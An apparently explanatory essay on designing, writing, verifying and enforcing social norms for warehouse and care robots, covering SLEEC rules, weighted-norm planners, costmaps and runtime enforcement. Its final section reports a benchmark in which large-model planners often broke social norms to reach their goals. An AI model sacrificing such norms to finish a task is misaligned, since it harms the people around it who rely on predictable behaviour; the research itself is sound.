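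A fixed place with a fallback would keep more of the predictability. *Control system and method for elevator-waiting position of robotic passenger* (2023), a European patent, describes a system that checks whether somebody has already occupied the robot's first-choice position. The warehouse could similarly paint a waiting bay a few metres back from each junction and a second one behind it. This would also resolve the conflict between yielding at the junction and keeping the aisle mouth clear. The robot couldn't see round the corner from there, so the site might need a sensor above the junction to signal to the robot when the picker has gone.

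Some researchers would rather make robots more like people. *Making Place for Social Norms in the Design of Human-Robot Interaction* (2016) argues that social robots should behave similarly to humans, and that social norms regulate interaction in real time as people follow one another's attention, intentions and emotions. A painted bay reflects almost none of this. Human customs also have a large practical advantage because most people on the site already know them.

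Whether a robot should copy people's custom or follow its own norm seems to depend on the custom. If eight pickers in ten already walk on the right, the robot should keep right too. The custom is simple, the robot can follow it perfectly, and a different norm would put most pickers in its way. Customs about who waits and who goes first are less suitable to copy, because people settle these with glances and half-steps that a robot may misread. In those cases, giving the robot its own simple norm is likely to work better, if people can learn it quickly.

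### Who decides, and whose time the norm saves

According to the article on Robohub, a robot should learn the norms of its community. In a warehouse, that community includes pickers, packers, supervisors, agency staff and visiting drivers. They may all be content with passing on either side, but they have different interests in who waits at a junction.

Suppose a picker needs 2 seconds to clear the junction and a loaded robot needs 5. Yielding would delay the robot by 2 seconds or the picker by 5, so letting the faster party go first wastes less time overall. Mitsubishi Electric used the same reasoning for a system at a hotel lift in Okinawa, which asks passengers to board before the robot because they move faster (*Human-facility interaction improving people’s understanding of service robots and elevators*, 2025). The rule is also courteous to passengers, but the time it saves would be reason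 enough to adopt it.

Yielding at a junction often affects a third party who isn't there, such as a packer at the end of the line who waits longer for the robot's tote each time it yields. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conflict in *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, with 30 people and a delivery robot. Each person played a bystander at a lift and, separately, a customer waiting for a delivery in an office. The robot either yielded to the bystander, pushed in ahead of them, or kept to the order of arrival.

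As bystanders, participants rated the robot's acceptability at 4.10 out of 7 when it pushed in, 5.20 when it yielded and 5.31 when it kept to the order of arrival. The last two scores did not differ significantly. As customers, they gave the three behaviours similar ratings. The researchers concluded that bystanders need a robot to respect the queue but not to yield.

The design doesn't quite support this conclusion. In the trials that followed the order of arrival, the participant always arrived first, so the participant boarded first in both those trials and the yielding trials. The study never tested a robot that arrived first and took its turn, which people might have resented. The customers' tolerance is also easy to overstate, because they watched a 35-second video however the robot behaved, so yielding never made their delivery later. A packer who misses a target because the robot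 stopped for 12 pickers may be less forgiving.

What people will accept from a robot also depends on what they have been told to expect. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, ran an interactive online study with 335 people, 93 per cent of whom had no previous experience with robots. The participants met a delivery robot at a lift too small to share. The researchers had described the robot beforehand as either submissive or assertive. It then asked politely for priority or demanded it, and either went in first or waited. Most participants accepted an assertive robot and gave it priority if it asked politely, but only if they had been told to expect an assertive robot.

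Announcing a norm may itself lead people to accept it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to introduce an unfamiliar norm but is also a reason for caution about surveys of staff. If an employer announces that robots have priority, most people may accept it a month later, partly because of the announcement. Their acceptance wouldn't show that the norm was fair. Nesta, a British innovation charity, raises the related problem of robots on urgent jobs. People give way to an ambulance, but a robot delivering food before it gets cold is doing something urgent without being important. An employer who alone decides what counts as urgent may include every late order.

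Staff may also resent a norm because of where it came from. *OfficeMate* (Pan, Tabatabaei and colleagues, 2025) tested an office assistant robot with seven people at a university. One participant suggested that a well-being robot could feel intrusive or insincere if the human resources department imposed it. The study was too small to show how common such reactions are, and the comment may not apply to transport robots, which aren't meant to improve anyone's well-being. Still, a site can reduce the risk with little effort by involving staff early.

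It makes sense to divide the work of choosing norms by what each party knows and stands to lose. The integrator knows what the robot can detect and how fast it can stop, so it should be able to reject norms that the robot can't keep. The employer is responsible for safety and pays for delays. The pickers know where encounters with robots go wrong. They could choose the passing side themselves, subject to a safety check, since the employer has little reason to prefer one side. The parties need to negotiate priority, and it would help to measure how long pickers, packers and robots wait under each option.

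People who work around robots don't always want more deference. Kim, Bak and Kim (2024), in *Which Robot Do You Prefer When Boarding an Elevator*, surveyed 374 office employees who share their workplace with real robots. How long a robot took to board and the position it boarded in both affected their satisfaction, but its perceived competence mattered most. A robot that delays the lift by deferring too much may please nobody.

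Norms may also need to vary between countries, though perhaps less than the literature on culture suggests. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) found significant differences between European and African participants in how they wanted a robot to approach them, but every group preferred an approach from the side. A manufacturer could reasonably build that preference into all its robots. It shouldn't build in a passing side, because even if most people worldwide prefer the right, everyone in a particular building may walk on the left. The manufacturer can instead supply the norm "keep to the site's passing side" and let each site specify the side.

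## Writing norms that staff can read and software can check

"Keep to the site's passing side" is short enough for a notice, but a robot can't follow it until somebody defines where an aisle begins, how soon the robot must be on the correct side, and what it does when a pallet is in the way. If the engineer who programs the robot settles these details alone, staff may never learn them. It is better to have one set of rules that pickers can read and a computer can check.

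### Collecting what people expect

Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in a particular scene, and a site could start the same way. It could show each picker a photograph of the junction and ask what the robot should do there, what it may do and what it must not do. It could then ask other pickers whether they would object if the robot did otherwise, to separate norms from habits.

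Many of the answers will be along the lines of "it should keep out of the way", which is no use to a planner. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how to turn such expectations into SLEEC rules. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The process has five stages:

1. Agree which principles are at stake, such as privacy or avoiding harm.
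2. Find a concrete stand-in for each principle, match it to something the robot can do, and write a first rule. For example, asking for consent can stand in for respecting someone's autonomy.
3. Ask what the rule might damage.
4. Settle any conflicts between principles, as far as possible.
5. Add exceptions, then take the longer rule back to stage 3.

The second stage eliminates many well-intentioned rules, because a rule can't depend on something the robot can't detect. But sometimes a rule is important enough that the site should buy the sensor it needs.

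### When, then, unless

Townsend and colleagues' main example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. The first rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects the user's wishes but might let people in the street see them undressed, so the first exception is that if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But a refusal might upset the user badly, so the second exception is that if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains anyway.

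*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) turns this form into a small formal language, developed with help from lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. The rule's writer first defines "events", which happen at an instant, and "measures", which the robot can look up at any time. A request to open the curtains is an event, and whether the user is dressed is a measure. Each rule has a trigger and a response, usually with a time limit, and may have exception clauses. In the formal version of the curtain rule, the robot has 60 seconds to open the curtains or 30 seconds to refuse.

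Time limits are also useful for duties to explain. A rule in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a system two minutes to explain an adaptation it has made. An "otherwise" clause can specify what the robot does if it misses a deadline. Prohibitions must also have a time limit, so that a rule can't permanently disable one of the robot's abilities.

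The experts who helped to design the language strongly preferred "unless" to the "if, then, else" of ordinary programming because they found it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. But Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not rule out her attending from Rome. Similarly, "the robot keeps right unless something is blocking the lane" doesn't specify what the robot does when the lane is blocked. A picker will probably expect it to go left, but it could stop and still comply. Exceptions in rules for a warehouse floor therefore need to specify what the robot does when they apply.

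The order of the exceptions can cause worse trouble. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, if several exceptions apply, the last one written wins. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the same order. Troquard and colleagues treat the second exception as an exception to the first, so it counts only if the first also applies. The two readings agree about the curtains, since a user who is dressed but distressed gets them opened either way. They disagree about this draft for the warehouse:

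*When the robot enters an aisle, it takes the right-hand lane within 2 seconds, unless something is blocking that lane, in which case it takes the left-hand lane, unless a person is in the left-hand lane, in which case it waits.*

| Right-hand lane | Person in left-hand lane? | Second exception depends on the first | Last exception wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No | Goes right | Goes right |
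| Clear | Yes | Goes right | Waits |
| Blocked | No | Goes left | Goes left |
| Blocked | Yes | Waits | Waits |

Most people would probably read the draft as Troquard and colleagues do. But an oncoming picker who keeps to their own right is in the robot's left-hand lane. If the last exception takes precedence, the robot stops whenever it meets a picker who is following the norm, which is the encounter the norm is meant to smooth. The fix is to write the second condition in full: "unless something is blocking the right-hand lane and a person is in the left-hand lane". Both readings then give the same result. The formal language also lets writers group clauses with curly brackets, but few pickers will want to read those.

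### Four norms for the aisle

Suppose the warehouse team corrects the passing rule and drafts three more:

- When a person is approaching a blind junction, the robot does not enter it for 5 seconds.
- When a person is approaching a blind junction and the robot is carrying glass, the robot does not enter it for 3 seconds.
- When the robot enters the aisle mouth on its way out, it enters the junction within 3 seconds.

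"Approaching" is undefined, and the robot can't see round the racking to tell whether someone is approaching. The team could use the sensor above the junction and define a person as approaching if they are within 5 metres of the junction and not moving away. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in about 3 seconds. The formal language has no "until", so the team has to choose how many seconds the robot waits and have the sensor report again while anybody is still there.

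The rule that keeps a robot carrying glass out of the junction for 3 seconds is redundant, because robots must already stay out for 5 seconds whatever they are carrying. The team can delete the glass rule from the software, though it may want to reassure whoever asked for it.

The other two rules conflict. Suppose the robot enters the aisle mouth when the cross-aisle is empty, and a picker comes within 5 metres one second later. The robot must enter the junction within 3 seconds of reaching the mouth, but it must also stay out until 6 seconds have passed.

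An "otherwise" clause fixes the rule about the mouth: the robot enters the junction within 3 seconds, otherwise it switches on its yielding light. Adding "unless a person is approaching" would not fix it, because in Getir Yaman and colleagues' language the software checks an exception's conditions as soon as the trigger occurs, and at that moment nobody was approaching.

Unfortunately, this creates a loophole. The robot may now leave its waiting bay while a picker is approaching, park in the aisle mouth, switch on the light and comply with every rule. The team has to add a rule to keep it in the bay. The set then looks like this:

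| Rule | When | The robot | Exception or fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | It enters an aisle | Takes the right-hand lane within 2 seconds | Unless something is blocking that lane, in which case it takes the left-hand lane; unless something is blocking the right-hand lane and a person is in the left-hand lane, in which case it waits |
| Junction | A person is approaching a blind junction | Does not enter the junction for 5 seconds | None |
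| Mouth | It enters the aisle mouth on its way out | Enters the junction within 3 seconds | Otherwise it switches on its yielding light |
| Bay | A person is approaching the junction and the robot is in the waiting bay | Does not enter the aisle mouth for 5 seconds | None |

### What checking software finds

People can find such faults by hand in four rules, but would struggle with twenty. Getir Yaman and colleagues' tool translates each rule into a mathematical process and runs the processes in pairs. Two rules conflict if their pair can reach a point where nothing is permitted, or where time can pass but no event can happen. The tool can also compare a robot's design with its rules.

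The researchers tested the tool on a firefighting drone and a dressing robot, using rules that they and five experts had written. It found 8 conflicts and 22 redundancies among the drone's 17 rules, and 3 conflicts and 6 redundancies among the dressing robot's 21. The experts agreed that all of them were real, and cut the drone's rules to 9 and the dressing robot's to 16. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mostly because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities. A site could avoid many such conflicts by agreeing on a glossary before anyone writes a rule.

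Checking pairs misses problems that involve three or more rules. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that translates the whole set into logic and offers five checks:

- whether triggering a rule always leads to a violation
- whether it does so in some situations
- whether a rule is redundant
- whether the rules still permit something the writers want to prevent
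- whether they prevent something the robot needs to do

The loophole in the aisle mouth is a fault of the fourth kind. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the fifth. A care robot had to call for help if its user was on the floor, unless the user did not agree to the call. An unconscious user can't agree, so the robot would never have called for help for someone in that state. The repair applied the exception only to responsive users, which meant that the robot needed a way to tell whether a user was responsive.

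The last two checks work only if someone has specified what to prevent or preserve, because the software can't infer on its own that unconscious people need ambulances.

In a first study of LEGOS-SLEEC, eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, wrote 233 rules, and the analysis identified 40 problems. The participants found the tool frustrating because it did not point out misspelt names or undefined events, and it made the cause of a conflict hard to find among irrelevant readings. Kolyakov and colleagues fixed these faults and tested the new version with four people, who all resolved problems faster than with the old one.

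This is weak evidence of an improvement, because each person used the two versions on different sets of rules. On one conflict, the doctor was quicker with the old version than the philosopher and the software engineer were with the new one. The study suggests that people who aren't programmers can use the software, but it doesn't show that the resulting rules are good or that a warehouse supervisor could manage without help.

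The number of rules is unlikely to be a problem for a warehouse. Troquard and colleagues proved that working out what a set of SLEEC rules requires is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every set. But Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to need tens of rules, not hundreds, and their tool can skip any pair of rules with no events in common. In the set of 21 rules, it had to examine only 49 of the 210 pairs.

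### Vague words and local meanings

Some words are hard to define in yes-or-no terms. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose representing them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In their version of the curtain example, each kind of garment has a score, and the user counts as dressed if the total reaches 0.8. Trousers at 0.5 and a shirt at 0.4 are enough, while a second pair of socks does not raise the total.

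For distress, the robot combines the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Rules classify each combination as low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the robot averages these according to how well each rule fits. A user who scores above 0.6 counts as highly distressed. Suppose the readings fit "medium" with a weight of 0.55 and "high" with a weight of 0.45:

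0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635

The robot opens the curtains, even though "medium" was the better fit. Assadi and Inverardi offer their method as an illustration and did not test it on users, so these numbers are placeholders. But the example shows that fuzzy logic only moves the sharp boundary from the word to a score, and somebody still has to choose the weights and the threshold.

This may be acceptable for distress, which has no natural boundary and which the robot has to estimate somehow, but it is a poor way to define "approaching" in a warehouse. When people have to predict what the robot will do, a crude definition that they can see is usually better than a subtle one. A picker can learn where 5 metres is, especially with a line on the floor, but can't calculate a weighted average of distance, speed and heading while pushing a trolley.

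Other words are clear enough but mean different things in different places. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti's 2018 framework handles this by separating a norm from its local meaning. It groups norms into an "institution", which refers only to roles, actions and kinds of object. A separate "grounding" links each role to particular people or robots, each action to something they can physically do, and each kind of object to real things on the site. For example, the institution might contain the norm "the yielding party waits in the waiting place". In a warehouse, the grounding could make the transport robot the yielding party and a painted bay the waiting place. A hospital could keep the same norm but use a linen robot and an alcove instead.

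The formal language for SLEEC rules allows a limited form of this, because a writer can name a constant and set its value at installation. Either approach lets a manufacturer maintain one set of norms for many customers. But norms that pass their checks in the abstract may still fail at a particular site. If the aisle mouth at a second warehouse is 4 metres long, a robot limited to 1.2 metres per second needs at least 3.3 seconds to drive through it, so it will always break the 3-second rule. Each site should therefore repeat the checks with its own measurements.

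### Teaching a robot its norms

Staff don't have to write every norm in advance. In *That's Mine!*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a robot that learned norms about ownership, such as not throwing away things that belong to somebody. People could state a rule, or the robot could generalise from examples. It also kept estimating who owned each object. If an action seemed to break a rule, the robot could infer that the object probably had an owner.

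The robot stored the norms it learned as explicit logical statements about actions and owners, which people could inspect. This is an advantage over a robot that only becomes less likely to repeat whatever annoyed someone, because a single correction can support several rules. If a picker says "not there" when the transport robot stops at the entrance to an aisle, the picker may want it to keep clear of the junction, a fire extinguisher or their own trolley. If the robot can state the rule it inferred, the picker can correct any mistake.

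In a warehouse, it would be sensible to treat a rule that a picker teaches the robot as a draft. It may conflict with other rules or suit only that picker, and it needs the same safety check as any other new norm. The robot can collect suggestions during the shift, and the team can check them before they take effect.

### The letter and the spirit of a norm

Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the Spirit of a Norm*, raise a more basic objection to explicit rules, which is that often no rigid interpretation of a norm's words captures its purpose. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a related difficulty for engineers, who find it very hard to write down as requirements what is obviously reasonable to people in a given situation.

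The four aisle rules already contain an example. The mouth rule applies to a robot leaving an aisle. Suppose a robot turns into an aisle, finds a pallet on the right and a picker on the left, and waits, as the passing rule requires. It is now stopped in the aisle mouth, where it blocks the junction as much as a departing robot would. Any picker could see that it is in the wrong place, but it has broken no rule, and no two rules conflict.

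An exception clause can repair this case. The team could have the robot look into the aisle first and wait in the cross-aisle if both lanes are occupied. Such exceptions help only when somebody has foreseen the situation and the robot can detect it, and they can themselves defeat the rule's purpose. One of Townsend and colleagues' sample rules is that the robot closes the curtains before dressing the user, unless the user is on the third floor or above. If a block of flats were later built across the road, its residents could see in, and the exception would no longer protect the user's privacy.

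Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions will be complete. They would stop adding exceptions when further work no longer increases confidence in the rule, and reopen the rule when new evidence turns up. They also record which principles each exception helps and harms. A warehouse could likewise write a line of purpose beside each rule, such as "so that people can get in and out of the aisle". The robot can't use that line, but whoever revises the rule can see from it what the rule was for.

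The site can also add a catch-all exception that sends the robot to the nearest free bay if a member of staff tells it to move. This lets someone who can see the problem judge what the norm's purpose requires. The exception doesn't help when nobody is in the aisle, but then the robot usually isn't obstructing anyone.

Alternatively, the robot could judge the rule's purpose for itself and depart from the rule when following it would defeat that purpose. This might produce better behaviour in unusual situations, but in ordinary ones the picker would have to guess whether the robot had found a reason to depart from the rule. For encounters that happen 60 times a shift, an occasional needless wait seems better than that guessing.

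### How many rules people can remember

Every exception adds to the set of rules that staff have to learn. Sixteen consistent rules are a small set for a computer, but staff may struggle to remember them all. If a picker has a 90 per cent chance of remembering each rule, independently of the others, the chance of remembering all of them is about 66 per cent for four rules and 19 per cent for sixteen. The evaluations of the checking tools don't show how well staff can learn the rules, because they involved people who write rules, not people who work beside the robot.

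Pickers don't need all the detail, however. The junction, mouth and bay rules all mean the same thing to someone with a trolley, so a notice could be as short as this:

- Robots keep right.
- Robots wait for you at blind junctions.
- If something is blocking a robot's side, it may come down yours.

The notice needs the third line because, although the robot uses the left-hand lane only if nobody is in it, a picker who turns into the aisle a moment later will find the robot coming straight towards them. An exception belongs on the notice if it changes what a person should expect to meet. The number of seconds the robot waits in its bay can stay in the full rule set, as long as anyone can look it up.

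A site can find the right length for the notice with a quick test. A week after the training, a supervisor can ask a dozen pickers what the robot will do at a junction and what it will do if a pallet is in its lane. If most of them get the second question wrong, keeping pallets out of the aisle may be easier than explaining the exception again.

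## Making the robot follow its norms

The warehouse team now has four written rules, but some part of the robot's software must act on them. Engineers can build the norms into the planner, so that it penalises plans that break them. They can also leave the planner unchanged and check its work, either by analysing the design in advance or by correcting the robot's actions while it runs. If a large AI model does the planning, they can state the norms to it in words. Sites can combine these methods, but some make it much harder for pickers to rely on the notice.

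### Planning with norms

A planner needs a model of what may follow from each action. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For the warehouse robot, a state might record the robot's position, whether it is carrying a tote, and whether the junction is blocked. If the robot waits one step at a blocked junction, the junction might clear with probability 1/4. The planner must find a policy, which specifies what to do in every state.

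Norms often concern the order in which things happen, which a description of a single state can't express. Linear temporal logic adds words for this:

- "Always p" means that p is true now and at every later step, as in "always, the robot is not waiting in the aisle mouth".
- "Eventually p" means that p is true now or at some later step, as in "eventually, the tote reaches the packing line".
- "p until q" means that q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before then, as in "the robot stays out of the junction until nobody is approaching".

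The SLEEC language lacks "until", so the team used a 5-second wait. But a rule containing "until the picker has crossed" would be impossible to satisfy if the picker turned back.

The meaning of "eventually" also depends on whether the run ends. In an endless run, a robot can satisfy it by delivering a tote next year. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) uses a version of the logic for runs that end, which suits a warehouse better because the tote has to arrive before the shift ends.

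Earlier planners that combined temporal logic with Markov decision processes looked for the policy most likely to satisfy every formula. This fails when norms conflict. If no policy can satisfy them all, every policy has a probability of zero, and the planner can't tell a brief lapse from a disaster. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, solved this by letting the robot suspend a norm at a price. Their method works as follows:

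1. Write each norm as a temporal-logic formula and give it a weight for its importance.
2. Translate each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events unfold and so keeps track of how the norm stands.
3. Combine the automata with the Markov decision process, so that each state also records how every norm stands.
4. At each step, have the robot choose a physical action and also choose, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. When the robot suspends a norm, that norm's automaton ignores the step and the robot pays the norm's weight.
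5. Find the policy with the lowest expected payment among those that satisfy every norm on the steps that still count.

The total payment is the violation cost:

Viol = Σ γᵗ × wᵢ × sᵢ(t), summed over all steps t and all norms i

Here wᵢ is the weight of norm i, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if the robot suspends that norm at step t and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for a little less and the total stays finite. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, describes the same idea as deleting as few steps as possible from a record of everything the robot did until the rest satisfies the norm. The penalty for violating that norm is the discounted number of deleted steps multiplied by the norm's weight.

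Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people who are already talking (5), not to get damaged (200), and not to let people get injured (40,000). When a puddle could have damaged the robot, it waited three steps for the water to evaporate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for waiting was 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for damage. When the robot found broken glass and had no way to warn anyone, it vacuumed it up and accepted the damage. Leaving the glass for even one step would have carried a penalty of about 5,001, because the person had a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room.

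In the last scenario the person was on the phone and the robot could warn them. It interrupted the call and then left the glass on the floor for good. The expected penalty was 3.96 for the interruption and 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 for a permanently dirty room, totaling less than the penalty of 200 for damage. This may be reasonable, but it depends on the discount factor, here 0.99, which few people would think of as part of a norm. If the factor were 0.996, the penalty for the dirty room would be 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass.

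Because the weight on an injury is finite, the robot will also accept some risk of injury to avoid lesser violations. If a dirty room has a weight of 100 and an injury has a weight of 40,000, the robot would accept an injury risk of just under 1 in 400 to avoid leaving a room dirty forever. A site should therefore never give a safety limit a weight. The planner should reject every action that breaks a safety limit and weigh only the remaining actions.

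### A change of weights that staff cannot see

Suppose the transport robot reaches the aisle mouth with a tote and finds a pallet truck blocking the junction. The truck has a one-in-four chance of moving off at each step, so waiting would take four steps on average. The robot could instead take one step to cut through a packing bay beside the junction, but somebody is working in the bay. Or it could turn round, use the other cross-aisle and deliver the tote late.

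Each option breaks a norm. The site has set the weights at 5 per step for waiting in the aisle mouth, 10 per step for crossing an occupied bay, and a single charge of 3 for arriving late. Ignoring the discount, the costs are:

| Option | Cost with lateness at 3 | Cost with lateness at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the aisle mouth | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Cut through the occupied bay | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
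| Go round and arrive late | 3 | 12 |

The robot goes around the bay. Then customers complain about late orders, and a manager raises the weight for lateness from 3 to 12. Cutting through the bay now has the lowest total penalty. The norms on the notice haven't changed and the robot looks the same, but a packer who has worked undisturbed in the bay for months now has a robot driving through it.

Even a packer who knew the new weights couldn't always predict what the robot would do without also knowing the robot's estimate of the truck's chances of moving. If the truck were almost certain to move after one step, the penalty for waiting would be only about 5, and the robot would wait.

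One remedy is to rank the most important norms strictly instead of weighting them, which Kasenberg and Scheutz mention as an alternative for future work. A norm such as "Robots take the long way round rather than cross a bay where somebody is working" is short enough to post on a notice, and no change to the weight for lateness can override it. But the robot would then accept an hour's delay to avoid disturbing somebody for a moment. That seems acceptable for the two or three norms that people rely on most, and the site can use weights for the rest. A site that keeps its weights should list common dilemmas, run the planner on all of them whenever somebody changes a weight, and tell staff if any of the robot's choices change.

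Choosing the weights is hard. Kasenberg describes an algorithm that infers them from behaviour by finding the weights that make the observed behaviour closest to optimal. In the warehouse, this would show which norms pickers break when they are in a hurry, but the pickers may not want a robot to break the same ones.

The method also becomes slow as norms accumulate. For every physical action, it has to consider each combination of keeping and suspending norms, which means 16 combinations for four norms and 65,536 for sixteen. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that it quickly becomes intractable even for moderately sized sets of norms. It also assumes that the robot knows the probability of every outcome, but nobody knows the exact chance that a pallet truck will move. Yu, Li and colleagues relax this assumption in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025). Their planner handles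 actions for which some of the uncertainty has no known probabilities, and they demonstrated it on a mobile robot in a grid of hexagons.

### Keeping right by raising the price of the left

A norm about which side to use is much simpler to implement. Most mobile robots already plan with a costmap, a grid of the floor in which each square has a penalty, and look for the route with the lowest total. *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds norms to this grid. A language model reads an instruction such as "keep to the right side of the road" and reduces it to four items: the object it concerns, the preferred side, the speed, and whether the robot may drive over the object. The robot finds the object with its camera and laser scanner. The software then raises the penalty for squares on the wrong side, and an ordinary planner chooses the route.

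Huo and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a physical robot. They report that it completed more tasks than the comparison systems and took paths closer to the ones people preferred. The language model only translates the instruction, so engineers can inspect its output before the robot moves.

The translation weakens the norm, however. Huo and colleagues define the problem as finding a path that satisfies every instruction, but a high penalty only discourages the robot from using the wrong side. Suppose the penalty per metre in the warehouse aisle falls steadily from 200 at the left-hand racks to 50 at the right-hand racks. The penalty is then 162.5 per metre in the middle of the left lane and 87.5 in the middle of the right lane. The robot has just collected a tote on the left, and its next one is also on the left. Crossing to the right lane and back adds a penalty of 225.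 If the next tote is less than 3 metres away, the total penalty is lower if the robot stays on the left.

A picker who comes round the corner while the robot is driving on the left will find it on the wrong side. Raising the penalty for driving on the left would shorten these stretches, but the robot would cross back and forth more often. If the site's managers accept the stretches, they should add them to the notice as an exception. The benefit of a soft penalty is that the planner can move the robot to the left when a pallet blocks the right lane, without needing a separate rule.

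### Checking the design before the robot runs

Engineers who don't want to rebuild the planner can check whether the robot's design obeys the rules. This verification compares the rules with a model of a particular robot, whereas checking the rules against one another shows only that a robot could follow them all. In the method Calinescu and colleagues describe for SLEEC rules, engineers draw the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning. Software then searches for any sequence of events that the design allows but the rules forbid.

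Their example is again the care robot that must call for help when its user is on the floor, this time with a four-minute limit. In one candidate design, the engineers have inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The software finds this sequence:

1. The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and goes to fetch ingredients.
2. The user falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
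4. Two more minutes pass, the user agrees to a call, and the robot makes it.

The call comes after five minutes, a minute too late. The fault came from an ordinary decision about the order of tasks, not from a rule that ranks cooking pasta above people's safety. A test in which the user fell while the robot was idle would have missed it. The warehouse robot could have the same kind of fault if its software finishes lifting a tote before it reads a message from the junction sensor.

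A successful verification covers every sequence in the model, which testing cannot do, but it applies only to the model. If the junction sensor reports instantly in the diagram but takes half a second in reality, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second will travel 60 centimetres before it receives the signal that somebody is coming. Calinescu and colleagues list the link between abstract events and a robot's actual sensing and movement among the unsolved problems. Existing tools can generate the robot's code from a verified diagram, which removes one way for the code to differ from the diagram.

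### Correcting the robot while it runs

Runtime enforcement adds a separate software layer around the planner that intervenes when a rule applies. In the version that *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes, a monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions the rules mention. An enforcer determines what the rules require, and an executor turns those requirements into tasks that override the robot's existing plan. Staff can replace the rules while the robot is running, without changing the planner.

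The researchers tested the system on 750 random combinations of conditions from a care-robot scenario with nine rules, and it selected the correct response every time. The whole process took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, during which the warehouse robot would travel about 9 and 12 centimetres respectively. That is fast enough for choosing a lane, but the safety system should still handle collision prevention. The time to process the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The warehouse has six clauses, and even sets of about 300 took less than 300 milliseconds.

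The perfect score shows that the researchers translated the rules correctly. It is little evidence of how well a robot would recognise the conditions, because the test software supplied them directly. The team also ran one rule on a physical humanoid called ARI, which showed a patient exercises and asked how to proceed. That prototype did not yet handle time limits, which all four warehouse rules have.

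A site should also check how its enforcement software orders exceptions. In the paper's description, the last exception that applies takes priority, but in its rule template, a later exception applies only if the earlier ones do too. The warehouse's corrected passing rule gives the same result under both versions.

The robot needs to keep checking an action while carrying it out. It may enter the aisle mouth when nobody is near, and a picker may appear a second later. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a governance layer in 1,000 simulated trials. It blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions before they began, and simpler methods that only filter actions in advance did equally well. But when conditions changed partway through an action, the simpler methods detected none of the resulting violations. The governance layer detected 61.3 per cent of them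 and reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100 to 22.2 per cent.

That is a large improvement, but it leaves more than one unsafe case in five. More sensitive monitoring would catch more violations but presumably also cause more needless stops, which pickers would find hard to predict. A sensor fixed above the junction may help more than better software on the robot, because it can see round the corner.

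Enforcement is also limited to rules that somebody has written, and faster hardware won't change that. The robot that turned into an aisle, found both lanes occupied and stopped in the entrance would pass every check.

### Stating norms to a learned planner

Large AI models that take in images as well as text can now plan a robot's actions from a camera view and an instruction. They have learned a lot about how people behave, so they may not need written norms. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, collecting a parcel from a busy counter, and mopping a floor with a shared mop. In every scene, the planner could reach its goal either by following a social norm or by breaking it.

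GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned all 550 scenes at three levels of guidance. The first level gave only the goal, such as going to a bin across the road. The second added an instruction to follow a broad category of rules, in this case traffic rules. The third stated the specific rule, which was to use the crosswalk. Everything else stayed the same, and the researchers scored what the planner did, ignoring its explanations.

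| Share of trials | Goal only | Category added | Specific rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Followed the norm and reached the goal | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Failed because the planner missed the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Failed by sacrificing the norm or the goal to the other | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

Without guidance, the planners reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of the 1,650 trials, but in 779 trials they reached it while breaking the norm. Stating the norm helped a great deal and changed the typical failure from overlooking the norm to failing to combine it with the task.

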